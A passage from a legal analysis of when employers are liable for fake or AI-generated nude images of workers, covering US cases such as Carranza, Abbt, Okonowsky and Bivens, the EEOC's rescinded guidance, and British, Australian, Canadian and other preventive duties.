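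The court in *Carranza* did not find that anyone had used AI or even altered the photograph, though lawyers often cite it as a deepfake case. It described a woman who was not Carranza but had similar facial features, and used the heading "Nude Look-alike Photo". The investigator tried to obtain the file's metadata but learned that she would need the device the photograph came from, which she never traced.

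Press coverage of the verdict is a likely source of the confusion. The Los Angeles Times' *$4-million verdict for LAPD captain over fake nude photo shared by cops* (2022) called the photograph "doctored" and reported that somebody had digitally altered the woman's face to resemble Carranza's. *Red Flags for Employers*, by the law firm WSHB, went further and described it as an AI-generated deepfake. That was technically possible in 2018, but nothing in the appeal court's account supports the description.

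If the photograph was of another woman, it was not a synthetic intimate image. The case is still a useful precedent for such images because the officers believed the photograph showed Carranza, as they would with a convincing fake. The court relied on that belief, the officers' remarks and the effect on Carranza's work, none of which would change if software had produced the picture.

### Abbt v. City of Houston

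Melinda Abbt, a Houston firefighter, made a nude video for her husband and saved it on a laptop that she took to the fire station. Around 2008 a captain, Chris Barrientes, obtained a copy, which he said came in an anonymous email. He showed it to a district chief, David Elliott, who told him not to discuss it with anyone else and then asked for access to watch it again. Both men watched it repeatedly over several years. Abbt found out in May 2017, when Elliott confessed to her husband. A city-employed therapist diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress disorder, and she never returned to work.

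The district court dismissed Abbt's harassment claim, partly on the ground that her disorder was caused by learning of the viewings rather than by the viewings themselves. In *Abbt v. City of Houston*, Judge King (2022), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected this distinction. King reasoned that without the viewings Abbt would have had nothing to discover, and that the pain was just as real when she learned of them years later. King added that a contrary rule would make harassment lawful if the harassers hid it for long enough.

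The court concluded that a reasonable person could find the repeated viewing severe enough under Title VII, although Abbt could name only three men who had seen the video. It gave weight to living conditions in a fire station, where she would have to eat and sleep beside colleagues who might have watched it. She also could not be sure they had stopped sharing copies. The court returned the claim for trial, so *Abbt* establishes only that a jury could find such conduct severe enough.

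Much of this reasoning also applies to a fake. The depicted worker would still have to work beside people who had seen the image and would not know who else had a copy. However, an employer could fairly point out that King called the men's conduct "invasive and violative" and noted that Barrientes might have committed a crime under Texas law by distributing the video, whereas a fake involves no theft of a private recording. *Carranza* helps answer this objection, because the photograph in that case did not show Carranza's body and the court still relied on *Abbt*. But that court applied California law, and neither appeal applied the federal test to a false image.

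### Weaker claims

Carranza might have had more difficulty in a federal court. A provision that California's legislature added in 2019 requires only that harassment disrupt the victim's "emotional tranquility in the workplace" or make it harder for her to do her job as usual, and a single incident may be enough. The appeal court acknowledged that the threshold used to be quite high and held that some older decisions were no longer useful. In *Isasi*, by contrast, the federal judge asked whether sexist intimidation, ridicule and insult had "permeated" the workplace. *Abbt* suggests that a claim like Carranza's could still reach a federal jury, but the outcome would be less certain.

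Even in California, two of the twelve jurors did not think that the harassment of Carranza was severe or pervasive. She would have lost her verdict if two more had agreed with them, because nine jurors must agree in a civil case there. The facts were also unusually bad for an employer, since the victim held a high rank, the image circulated widely, she repeatedly asked for help and no one was disciplined. A worker who can prove only that two colleagues once looked at a picture has a much weaker case, because courts generally reject claims based on isolated incidents unless the incidents are extremely serious.

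Such a claim failed in the New York case *Anderson v. Abodeen* (2006). A security guard alleged that his supervisor had maliciously shown coworkers nude photographs that the guard had taken of himself for his second job as a model. According to Counsel Stack, an appeal court unanimously upheld the dismissal of his claim, so the judges did not think the alleged conduct was enough even for a trial. The comparison with a secretly made fake is imperfect, because the photographs were authentic and the guard had made them for professional use.

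Repeated ridicule about an intimate image can determine whether a hostile workplace claim proceeds. Pospis Law's *Sexual Harassment Claims, Arising From Ridicule Associated With Dissemination of "Intimate Image"* (2023) quotes a decision that allowed a woman's claim to proceed because her supervisor had allegedly mocked her about a leaked intimate image several times, in front of a colleague, after she had said it made her uncomfortable. She also alleged that the supervisor had sent her sexual text messages, so the judge could consider a continuing pattern of conduct. Colleagues' later comments about a synthetic image may likewise be easier to prove, and more damaging, than the first time somebody showed it round.

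### The EEOC's guidance and its rescission

In April 2024 the EEOC wrote that sharing "real or computer-generated intimate images" without consent can contribute to a hostile work environment if it affects the workplace. Its example involved authentic pictures. A cook threatened to publish explicit images of a server who had broken up with him, then posted them on social media and tagged some of their coworkers. The server overheard colleagues making fun of the pictures and found it hard to keep going to work. The EEOC concluded that the threats, the post and the rest of the cook's conduct together created a hostile work environment.

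The guidance also covered conduct outside the workplace. Messages sent through an employer's email, chat or video system are within the work environment. A post on a private account can contribute to a hostile environment if it targets a coworker and she learns of it, or if colleagues see it and discuss it at work. But a man's sexist posts about dating did not contribute to a hostile environment for a coworker who found them, because they had nothing to do with the firm or its employees.

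On 22 January 2026 the Commission voted 2–1 to rescind the whole document. Chair Andrea Lucas and Commissioner Brittany Panuccio voted for rescission and Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal voted against it (Paretti, *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment*). The Commission skipped the usual public comment period, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Lucas had voted against the EEOC's guidance in 2024 because of its section on gender identity. *Federal* (Boyle, 2026) explains that a federal court later vacated the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity. The EEOC then lacked the quorum it needed to withdraw the document. Once it had a quorum, it rescinded the whole document, including the passage on intimate images, although that passage was not the reason for the rescission.

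The legal test did not change. The guidance never had the force of law, and when the EEOC (2026) announced the vote, Lucas said that the federal statutes and the Supreme Court's interpretations of them remained in place. Pospis Law's *Navy Employee Sufficiently Alleges Hostile Work Environment Sexual Harassment Under Title VII* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision in which a federal court in California restated the established elements. Workers can still rely on the court decisions behind the guidance, but they have lost an official statement that fake intimate images can count as harassment, which a lawyer could have cited to a hesitant employer or judge.

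The EEOC's shorter *Small Business Fact Sheet* was still on its website on 25 August 2026, at least several months after the agency rescinded its guidance. The fact sheet lists "AI-generated and deepfake images and videos" among the pornography and sexually demeaning depictions that people may share as a form of harassment. The agency had first issued a fact sheet for small businesses alongside the guidance, according to JD Supra's *EEOC Updates Workplace Harassment Guidance*. The version online in August still referred readers to the rescinded guidance for the rules on liability, and leaving it up looks more like an oversight than a decision to preserve it. An employer can reasonably treat the fact sheet as the agency's published advice, but, like the guidance, it doesn't bind courts.

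### Applying the test to the four-stage example

At the first stage, the worker has made a fake nude of his colleague at home and nobody else has seen it. She has no claim under Title VII because she doesn't know about the image and so cannot perceive her workplace as hostile. In a separate opinion in *Abbt*, Judge James Ho noted, as a "curious consequence" of this rule, that a victim who learns of the misconduct only after leaving her job also has no claim, because it never altered her working conditions.

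If she learns of the image while she still works there, she can cite *Abbt* to show that late discovery does not defeat a claim. But Barrientes and Elliott watched a video at work and showed it to each other, whereas this man acted alone at home. Her best argument is that she now has to work beside him. The EEOC accepted similar reasoning about a worker whose coworkers attack him in the street and then turn up at his workplace, though a physical attack is a much stronger case than a private picture. In Britain, the secret image has no effect on her until she finds out, and if he made it for his own gratification, he probably did not have the purpose that section 26 requires.

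When he shows the picture to two coworkers, the number of viewers is about the same as in *Abbt*. But a single viewing is far less than the years of repeated viewing in that case, and it may not be enough under Title VII if nothing follows. Her claim is stronger if the men comment on her body, bring up the picture again or start treating her differently, and if she learns of it. California's rule on single incidents and the British test would both help her, since anyone could reasonably feel that a fake nude of them shown to colleagues violated their dignity.

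Her claim is much stronger at the third stage, when he posts the image in a work chat. She may see the post herself, and she will know that her colleagues have seen it or can see it. The image is on a work channel and, unlike the memes in *Isasi*, it depicts her. The parties could still dispute whether a single post is severe enough, particularly if someone removes it within minutes. If it stays up and colleagues react to it or save copies, she can point to frequency as well as severity.

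Posting the image publicly enlarges the audience but does not necessarily strengthen an employee's claim that her workplace is hostile. If colleagues find the picture and talk about it at work, her position resembles that of the server in the EEOC's example. If no colleague has seen it, she must rely on her knowledge that a coworker published it and her fear that others at work will find it. *Abbt* supports giving weight to that fear, but Abbt already knew that three men in her department had watched the video.

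## Whose conduct the employer answers for

A worker who proves that a fake nude made her workplace hostile must still show why her employer should answer for it. Under Title VII, that depends mainly on who harassed her. The employer is automatically liable for harassment by its most senior people and, subject to one defence, by supervisors. It is liable for harassment by ordinary coworkers only if it was negligent. Most federal appeals courts also apply a negligence standard to harassment by customers and other outsiders, but one now requires proof that the employer intended the harassment.

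An employee can harass a colleague by sharing an image that someone else made. In *Carranza*, the city was liable for officers who shared the photograph, although nobody established who had first circulated it. Employees who pass round a fake made by a stranger can likewise be harassing their coworker.

### Owners and supervisors

Title VII prohibits discrimination by an "employer", which is usually an organisation, and an organisation can act only through people. Judge Readler (2025), in *Bivens v. Zep, Inc*, explained that courts treat owners, partners, corporate officers and some high-level managers as the organisation itself. If the owner of a firm creates a hostile environment with a fake nude of an employee, the firm is liable regardless of how good its policies are.

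For supervisors below that level, the rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions of 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. A court applies it in three steps:

1. The court decides whether the harasser was the victim's supervisor. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the term to people whom the employer has empowered to take "tangible employment actions" against the victim, such as firing or demoting her. A team leader who only hands out daily tasks counts as a coworker.
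2. It asks whether the harassment led to such an action. If a manager demotes a woman because she objected to his fake of her, the employer is liable and has no defence. The reason is that he could demote her only by using authority the employer had given him.
3. If there was no such action, the employer can avoid liability by proving two things: that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid harm.

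The requirement to show that the victim acted unreasonably can be a serious problem for employers in cases about synthetic images. A worker can't report an image she doesn't know about. If she complains as soon as she finds out, the employer can't show that she acted unreasonably and, on a literal reading of the rule, loses even if it responds perfectly. But in *McCurdy v. Arkansas State Police* (2004), a federal appeals court excused an employer that had responded promptly to a single incident.

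The defence is more useful against a worker who knew about the image and said nothing, because courts seldom accept a general fear of retaliation as an excuse. The eSafety survey of Australian workers found that many victims stay silent.

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act gives employers less protection. It makes them strictly liable for harassment by supervisors, so a good complaint procedure is no defence. California also defines supervisors more broadly, to include people who use independent judgement to direct others' work. The state's Supreme Court held in *State Department of Health Services v. Superior Court* (2003) that an employer can reduce the damages, but not escape liability, by showing that the victim could reasonably have avoided some of the harm by complaining. The court recognised an exception for harassment that arises from a completely private relationship unconnected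 with the job. That exception would not easily cover a manager who makes a fake sexual image of a subordinate he knows only through work.

### Doe v. The Nature Conservancy

The limits of the supervisor rule would have mattered in the Minnesota suit against The Nature Conservancy, an environmental nonprofit, if the parties had not settled. In 2024 five women sued the nonprofit and a former associate director of its regional chapter. According to MPR News (2024), they alleged that he had used his "position of power and authority over the plaintiffs" to photograph them regularly on work trips and at events, often during fieldwork. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Suit* (2024) reports that they also alleged he altered photographs to make them sexual and posted them on social media. He had held the post since 2011, and the nonprofit fired him in September 2022.

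His title alone would not have made him a supervisor under *Vance*. The women would have needed evidence that he could fire or demote them, or that the people who made those decisions relied on his recommendations. If they had it, the nonprofit would have had to prove its defence, and it could not have blamed them for failing to report pictures they had not yet discovered. Otherwise, the women would have had to show that the nonprofit knew or should have known what he was doing.

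His job allegedly gave him opportunities to photograph the women, which connects the images to their work. But under *Vance*, access to victims does not make a coworker a supervisor.

### Coworkers and notice

When the harasser is a coworker, the victim must prove that the employer knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to take reasonable corrective action. Employers are ordinarily liable for wrongs that employees commit to further the business, but sexual harassment rarely furthers it. According to Readler, the traditional justification for holding employers liable anyway is that they can control their employees at work.

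An employer has notice when a complaint reaches someone responsible for dealing with harassment or passing reports on. The worker does not have to use legal terms or know who made the image. The employer has notice even if the manager who receives the complaint does not realise that the picture is fake, since the manager has good reason to act if employees are sharing a nude picture of a colleague, real or fake.

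An employer can have notice even if its senior managers have heard nothing. In Whatcom County, two supervisors, a sergeant and a lieutenant, failed to pass on a detective's complaint, and a court could well treat what they knew as the county's own knowledge.

An employer "should have known" if the harassment was so open or widespread that reasonably attentive managers would have discovered it. The watch commander's show of hands about compromising photographs in *Carranza* is strong evidence of this. Two coworkers looking at a phone usually would not be enough, because what ordinary employees know does not count as the employer's knowledge unless its policy requires them to report harassment. An employer would have more trouble explaining how it missed an image in a work chat, particularly if a manager belonged to the chat or the company used software to scan it for explicit content.

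### Private accounts: Okonowsky v. Garland

A coworker can make a fake on his own phone and publish it from his own account while off duty. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered off-duty posts of this kind in 2024.

Lindsay Okonowsky was the psychologist for a high-security unit in a federal prison in Lompoc, California. In January 2020, Steven Hellman, a lieutenant who oversaw the unit's guards, started an anonymous Instagram page. In *Lindsay Okonowsky v. Merrick Garland*, Judge Wardlaw (2024) described hundreds of posts, many of them sexist or racist memes about the prison. One was a joke about the unit's all-male guards having group sex with Okonowsky at her home during a party she had invited them to. Others mocked her with pictures of women who resembled her.

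Okonowsky complained the day after Instagram recommended the page to her. The acting safety manager told her the posts were funny. So did the human-resources manager, who followed the page and knew that Hellman ran it. The prison gave the investigation to Hellman's supervisor, who told Okonowsky he saw no problem with the page. Two months after her complaint, the prison sent Hellman a letter ordering him to stop, but he kept posting almost daily for at least three more weeks. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit*, a law firm's summary of the decision, describes the letter as "too little, too late". Okonowsky transferred to a prison in Texas in January 2021.

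The trial court dismissed her claim, reasoning that the posts it considered relevant "occurred entirely outside of the workplace". The Ninth Circuit reversed. Wardlaw wrote that the crucial question was whether the conduct had an unreasonable effect on Okonowsky's working environment, wherever Hellman was when he posted.

Much of the evidence connected the page with the prison. About half of its 235 followers worked there, and the posts referred to staff, inmates and events that outsiders would not have recognised. Okonowsky saw colleagues discussing the page at work, and Hellman appeared to have posted from the prison at least once. Okonowsky also depended on the guards for her safety, and Thompson Coburn (2024), another law firm, notes that she relied on Hellman to oversee the guards. She feared that men who mocked her online might not help if an inmate attacked her.

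The prison had also weakened its own argument by telling Hellman that his posts appeared to violate its anti-harassment policy. An employer that applies its policy to off-duty posts will have difficulty arguing that they have nothing to do with work, but it can discipline people for them, which is better than having no power to stop them.

The supervisor rule did not apply, despite Hellman's rank, because the trial court rejected the argument that he was Okonowsky's supervisor and she did not appeal against that ruling. She therefore had to show that the prison's response was inadequate. The Ninth Circuit held only that a jury could find in her favour.

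Wardlaw left open whether conduct wholly unrelated to work could by itself support a claim. The government had relied on an earlier case, *Fuller v. Idaho Department of Corrections*, in which a woman's coworker, who was also her romantic partner, raped her twice outside work. In cases like that, the Ninth Circuit focuses on how the employer responded.

Other courts have drawn the boundary differently. Foley & Lardner's *Blurred Lines for Today's Workplace* describes a decision in which a worker lost because she was on leave at the time, so the supervisor's conduct had not affected her work environment. It contrasts this with decisions by the First and Seventh Circuits, where the courts consider whether the conduct had consequences in the workplace.

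A fake nude posted on an anonymous account that no colleague follows, with no mention of the woman's job, would be close to the limit of what her employer answers for. Making it from her staff portrait would add little to the connection with work, because the audience would still have no link to the workplace. That connection becomes much stronger if colleagues find the account and start talking about it at work.

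### Customers and strangers

The usual federal rule for outsiders resembles the rule for coworkers. An employer is liable if it knew or should have known that a customer was harassing a worker and failed to take reasonable corrective action. An EEOC regulation, separate from the rescinded guidance, sets the same test and adds the employer's degree of control over the outsider as a factor. Readler counted six circuits that apply some form of negligence standard: the First, Second, Eighth, Ninth, Tenth and Eleventh.

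In *Lockard v. Pizza Hut* (1998), the Tenth Circuit reasoned that harassment by customers was more like harassment by coworkers than by supervisors. The Ninth Circuit has emphasised the employer's own conduct. In *Fried v. Wynn Las Vegas* (2021), a customer sexually propositioned a worker and her employer told her to go on serving him. The court held that such a response can itself create a hostile environment. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is the more persuasive basis for the majority rule, since an employer can often decide whether to keep a customer and who serves him.

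In *Bivens*, decided in August 2025, the Sixth Circuit rejected the negligence standard for outsiders' conduct. The court covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Dorothy Bivens sold cleaning products for Zep in the Detroit area. A motel manager she was visiting locked his office door behind her and asked her for a date. She refused, and he let her out. Her supervisor gave the client to another sales team after she reported the incident. Zep later eliminated her job and 22 others to cut costs. The court rejected her claims.

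Readler reasoned that because Title VII prohibits intentional discrimination, an employer can take on a harasser's intent only if the harasser is its agent, meaning someone who has agreed to act on its behalf and under its control. Supervisors and coworkers are agents, but the motel manager was not, so only Zep's own intent could make it liable. Bivens therefore had to show that Zep wanted the harassment to happen or was "substantially certain" that its actions would lead to it, and she had no evidence of either.

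Substantial certainty makes this test easier to meet than it may sound. Readler relied on *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), in which a hospital allegedly knew that a doctor was mistreating women but did nothing. If the hospital let him keep practising there, it could be substantially certain that the mistreatment would continue. Readler argued that many cases decided under the negligence standard would have ended the same way under his. The results differ when an employer should have known about harassment but didn't, or knew about one incident but had no strong reason to expect another.

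The argument from agency explains why a customer's intent does not automatically become the employer's. It is less convincing as a reason to reject negligence altogether, because an employer can be liable for a coworker's harassment without intending it, on the ground that it can control what happens at work. Readler also quoted *EEOC v. Costco* (2018) for the point that employers are not vicariously liable for customers, but that court upheld a jury's verdict against Costco over a customer who had stalked an employee. Zep would probably have won under the negligence standard too, since Bivens's supervisor reassigned the client as soon as he heard what had happened.

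In *When the Sixth Circuit Goes Rogue*, Hamlett criticises the decision as a new obstacle for employees. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Declining review does not mean the Court endorsed the decision, but it leaves workers in the Sixth Circuit's four states with a harder federal test than workers in most of the country.

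### Friedrichs v. Scripps Media

One of those states is Tennessee, where the meteorologist Bree Smith Friedrichs sued Scripps Media in federal court on 29 December 2025. She had worked for its Nashville television station, NewsChannel 5. HRD's *Nashville meteorologist claims Scripps ran sham probe, brushed off deepfakes* summarises her allegations that the company ignored years of harassment, conducted a sham investigation and dismissed her concerns about deepfakes. The case was undecided when HRD described it.

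Other accounts suggest that outsiders made the fakes, although that summary could be read as saying that colleagues did. The Tennessean's *Bree Smith said she's the victim of a semi-nude deepfake* (2025) reports that several social media accounts used faked pictures and sexual videos of Smith to scam her fans. FTVLive's *Nude Images of Anchor Were Not Real* quotes her testimony to Tennessee legislators about asking her employer for help: "I was told that nothing could be done".

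Her allegations about a colleague concern different conduct. According to The Independent, she alleges that a male forecaster used a sexist slur about several women and told her that her pregnancy was making her "so emotional" after a friend's baby died. Nashville Scene reports that she declined to renew her contract in January 2025 because of health problems she attributes to harassment and discrimination. NewsChannel 5 said it "strongly" disagreed with her lawyers' account and would defend itself.

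The two sets of allegations call for different tests. Scripps could be liable for the forecaster's remarks if it was negligent, assuming he was not her supervisor. For the scammers' images, under *Bivens* she would need evidence that Scripps wanted the harassment or was substantially certain that its own actions would cause it. Telling her that nothing could be done probably doesn't meet that test. The hospital in *Dunn* could have stopped the doctor from working there, but Scripps had no relationship with the scammers to end.

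A court that applied the negligence standard would ask what useful steps the station could have taken, such as reporting the accounts or warning viewers. Friedrichs might still use the station's response to the fakes as evidence of how it treated women who complained. If employees had shared the fakes at work, the coworker rule would cover that conduct, even in Tennessee.

### Negligent supervision and retention

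State law may also let a worker sue the employer for negligent supervision or negligent retention. An employer commits negligent supervision if it fails to take reasonable care to control an employee whom it knows, or should know, to be a danger to others. It commits negligent retention if it keeps such an employee in the job. The victim does not have to prove a hostile work environment or discrimination because of a protected trait for either claim.

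An employer can also be liable when the victim is not an employee. In *Doe v. XYC Corp.* (2005), a New Jersey company knew that an employee was viewing pornography on his work computer. He later used the computer to send nude photographs of his young stepdaughter to a website. An appeal court allowed a claim on the child's behalf to proceed, holding that the company had a duty to investigate and take effective action once it had notice.

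The employer's equipment mattered in that case. Under the traditional American rule, an employer has a duty to control an employee acting outside the scope of his job when the employee is on its premises or using its property. An employee who makes a fake at home on his own laptop is doing neither. Many states also bar employees from suing their employer for negligence over injuries at work, because workers' compensation is supposed to replace such suits, though exceptions vary by state.

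These claims are probably strongest when the maker has done it before. If an employer knows that a man has made a fake nude of one colleague and gives him only a mild warning, the next woman he depicts can argue that the harm was foreseeable.

### The British rule

Great Britain applies the same rule to managers and peers. Section 109 of the Equality Act 2010 treats anything an employee does "in the course of" employment as also done by the employer, even if the employer did not know of it or approve it. A worker therefore does not have to prove notice. In *Jones v Tower Boot* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that these words have their everyday meaning, so employees can act in the course of employment even when doing something completely contrary to their duties.

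The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the employee from committing the harassment or doing anything of that kind. It must have taken those steps before the harassment, so a prompt investigation afterwards does not excuse the original act. Old training may not be enough. In *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that an employer's training was stale and that refreshing it would have been a reasonable step.

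Posts on private accounts are harder to connect with employment. In *Forbes v LHR Airport* (2019), a security officer posted a racially offensive image on her personal Facebook page, and a colleague later showed it to Forbes at work. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding that the officer had not posted it in the course of employment. She was not at work and had not used the employer's equipment, and the post did not refer to the employer or its staff. A fake nude of a colleague does depict a member of staff, which gives a tribunal more reason to connect it with work. It also matters whose conduct the victim complains about, since showing an image to people at work is much more closely connected with employment than posting it from home.

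Outside the Equality Act, the test of vicarious liability is narrower and requires a close connection between the wrong and what the employer authorised the person to do. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee with a grudge published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A court could easily reach the same result where someone posts a fake nude to humiliate a colleague. Section 109 does not cover customers, whose conduct falls under a separate statutory duty.

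### The four-stage example with different makers

Suppose first that the maker is the woman's peer. If he makes the fake at home, an American employer is not liable, because it has no notice. A British employer probably isn't liable either, because a tribunal is unlikely to find that he acted in the course of employment. If he shows the picture to two coworkers at work, an American employer has a good argument that it neither knew nor should have known. A British employer could be liable for harassment even if it knew nothing, once the woman finds out, unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it.

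Posting the image in a work chat weakens the American employer's argument, because a manager may see the post and the employer may control the chat. In Britain, it also makes the connection with employment clear. If the employee then posts the image publicly from his own account, an American court following *Okonowsky* would look for effects at work, such as colleagues viewing the image or commenting on it, and would consider what the employer did after learning of them. A British employer could cite *Forbes* to argue that the public post was private conduct, but that argument would not cover the chat post.

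An American employer faces a greater risk if the harasser is a manager who can fire the woman than if he is a coworker, even if the image is identical. Once the manager shows it to two people and she finds out, she does not have to prove that anyone responsible for handling complaints knew. If the harassment is serious enough, the employer must prove the *Faragher-Ellerth* defence to avoid liability, and California does not allow that defence. If he fires her for objecting, the employer loses the defence under federal law too. A manager from another department who has no such power over her would count as a coworker under *Vance*, although his rank might make it easier for her to show that the employer should have acted.

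If the maker is a customer, the employer has no more reason to know about an image on his home computer than one on a peer's. But if he shows it to two employees during a visit and one of them tells a manager, the majority rule requires the employer to respond reasonably, for example by refusing to serve him or making sure the woman no longer has to deal with him. In the Sixth Circuit, a single unexpected showing would not make the employer liable. But if the employer knows that he keeps showing the image and still sends her to meet him, she can argue that further harassment was substantially certain.

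The same reasoning applies if he posts the picture in a chat the company shares with its clients, where the company can delete the post and remove him. If he posts it publicly, the employer has much less control. Under the majority rule, it would still have to take any reasonable steps available, but in the Sixth Circuit it would probably not be liable for the post. If its own employees download the picture and share it, they become the harassers, and the employer must answer for their conduct under the coworker rule.

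## The duty to prevent

A preventive duty legally requires an employer to act before anyone complains. Most American claims about harassment by coworkers are instead governed by a negligence standard, under which an employer has no duty to act on a fake nude until it knows, or should know, about the harassment. In the four-stage example, this duty would probably begin at the third stage, when the image appears in a work chat that a manager may read. A preventive duty would apply before the worker opened the staff directory, and the employer could breach it even if the worker never made a fake.

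Title VII contains no separate duty to prevent harassment. Prevention matters mainly because an employer needs evidence of reasonable care to defend itself when a supervisor harasses someone. Some states go further. California makes it unlawful to fail to take all reasonable steps necessary to prevent harassment, although a worker can sue for that failure only if harassment occurred. New York requires a written policy and yearly training. From 18 February 2027, employers there must also have workers acknowledge receiving the policy and keep the acknowledgments for six years, according to Littler's *New York Adds Acknowledgment Requirements for State Sexual Harassment Prevention Policies*. These records are useful in litigation but are poor evidence that workers read the policy.

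### Great Britain since October 2026

From 26 October 2024, the *Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023* required employers in Britain to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their employees in the course of their employment. The duty concerns unwanted conduct of a sexual nature, which includes a fake nude.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added the word "all" to the duty, so employers must now take "all reasonable steps". The change took effect on 30 October 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action to tackle harassment at work*, 2026). *Sexual harassment*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, explains that employers could previously choose some reasonable steps but must now "take them all with no exceptions". The law firm BCLP reads the new wording as requiring an employer to show that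 it could not reasonably have done more.

Suppose a company has a good policy and regular training but gives everyone an image editor that will undress people in photographs. Under the old wording, it could argue that the policy and training were reasonable steps and therefore enough. Now a tribunal can ask whether restricting the editor would also have been reasonable. If so, the company has breached its duty, however good its training was. What is reasonable still depends on the employer's size, sector and resources, so a café with six staff does not have to do everything a bank does.

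The new wording matches the defence that an employer can use when an employee harasses a colleague. The UK Government's *Power to make provision about “reasonable steps”*, a set of factsheets on the 2025 Act, gives consistency as the reason for the change. Before October 2026, an employer that missed one reasonable step could lose the defence but still argue that it had met the easier preventive duty. From then on, an employer that loses the defence will find it hard to deny that it also breached the duty.

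A worker cannot sue for breach of the preventive duty alone. She must first win a claim that involves sexual harassment and receive compensation. The tribunal must then consider whether the employer breached the duty, and if so it may increase her award by up to 25%. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, can act without a victim's claim, for example by issuing a notice that the employer has acted unlawfully. But *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2026), by the CIPD, the professional body for human-resources staff, notes that the EHRC told Parliament it had received no extra money to enforce the stronger duty. For most employers, a penalty is therefore still likeliest after harassment has occurred.

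Financial firms have a further reason to comply, because the Financial Conduct Authority's new rules on non-financial misconduct took effect on 1 September 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) advises that documented steps against harassment may also help a firm show that it manages the risk of such misconduct.

Acas (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,050 senior decision makers in April and May, and 41% did not know the change was coming. Some will have learned of it in the six months that remained, but probably not all.

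The government can also make regulations listing steps that count as reasonable, such as risk assessments or procedures for handling complaints. It expects to do so in 2027 or 2028, after a consultation. An employer that follows the list will still have to take any other steps that are reasonable in its circumstances.

### British liability for harassment by outsiders

Since the same date, British employers have also been liable for some harassment by customers, contractors and strangers. Under the *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025), an employer "must not permit a third party to harass" an employee. An employer does so only if the harassment occurs in the course of her employment and the employer failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the preventive duty, this provision lets her bring her own claim, and it covers harassment related to race, disability and other protected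 characteristics as well as sexual harassment.

An earlier British rule, in force from 2008 to 2013, made employers liable only if they knew of two previous incidents. The government knows of just two cases brought under it. The new rule has no such condition, and it is much easier for a worker to satisfy than the Sixth Circuit's test in *Bivens* because she does not have to prove what her employer intended.

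Harassment by outsiders is only somewhat less common than harassment by colleagues. In official survey data for England and Wales for the year to March 2025, 7.1% of people who had experienced sexual harassment in the previous 12 months said a colleague was responsible, and 5.2% said it was a client or member of the public they had met through work. These figures cover all kinds of sexual harassment, with no separate count for images.

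A "third party" is anyone except the employer and its employees. If a cleaner who works for another firm makes a fake nude of the receptionist and shows it to her at her desk, the receptionist's employer may be liable. It is less clear whether a television station is liable when viewers at home post fakes of one of its presenters. She is a target because of her job, but a tribunal would have to decide whether a viewer harasses her "in the course of" her employment if she first sees his post on her own phone in the evening. Her claim is stronger if the picture arrives through the station's own account or if managing viewers' comments is part of her work. Even then, the government accepts that employers can do less about third parties than about their own staff.

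### Duties in other countries

Australia's positive duty, which a 2022 amendment added to the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, is broader than the British one. Employers must take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate, as far as possible, sexual harassment, harassment on the ground of sex and workplace environments that are hostile because of sex. They must therefore act against degrading pictures of women even if the pictures are not intimate images. The Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches since December 2023, even without a complaint.

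Canada treats harassment largely as a matter of workplace safety. Employers under federal jurisdiction, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, must assess the risk of harassment together with workers' representatives, adopt a policy and train everyone at least every three years. Most other employers come under provincial law. Ontario requires a harassment policy and a programme to carry it out, and in 2024 it extended its definition of workplace harassment to cover harassment through information and communications technology. This approach suits fake images fairly well because an inspector can ask for a risk assessment without having to find a victim.

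South Korea requires employers to train workers on sexual harassment every year, although very small workplaces may hand out or display the material instead. Employers there must act on harassment by customers only if the harassed worker asks for help. India's Sexual Harassment of Women at Workplace Act 2013 requires every workplace with at least ten workers to set up an internal complaints committee. Employers must also run awareness programmes and keep women safe from people they come into contact with at work. The Act does not protect men, so a male worker whose colleagues make a fake nude of him has to rely on other laws.

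Britain, Australia and Canada have ratified the Violence and Harassment Convention (C190) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Article 9 requires ratifying countries to pass laws that make employers take preventive steps "commensurate with their degree of control", including a policy, an assessment of risks and training. The convention expressly covers harassment through work-related communications, including electronic ones. It binds states, so a worker cannot normally use it to sue her employer.

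| Duty | Who enforces it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, sexual harassment | EHRC; employment tribunals | Notices from the EHRC; up to 25% extra compensation after a successful claim |
| Great Britain, harassment by outsiders | Employment tribunals; EHRC | Compensation to the worker |
| Australia, positive duty | Australian Human Rights Commission; federal courts | Compliance notices and court orders; the 2022 amendment set no fine for the breach itself |
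| Canada, federal employers | Federal Labour Program | Penalties of up to C$250,000; prosecution in serious cases |
| Ontario | Provincial labour inspectors | Fines of up to C$2 million for a convicted company |
| South Korea, annual training | Ministry of Employment and Labor | Fine of up to 5 million won, a few thousand US dollars |
| India | Government authorities; magistrates' courts | Fine of up to 50,000 rupees; double for a repeat offence, with possible loss of a business licence |
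| ILO Convention 190 | ILO supervisory bodies | Published criticism of the state |

The Korean and Indian fines are too small to worry a large company. Canadian penalties could worry one, but the maximum is a poor guide to what an employer would pay for an outdated policy.

### Preventing fake images in practice

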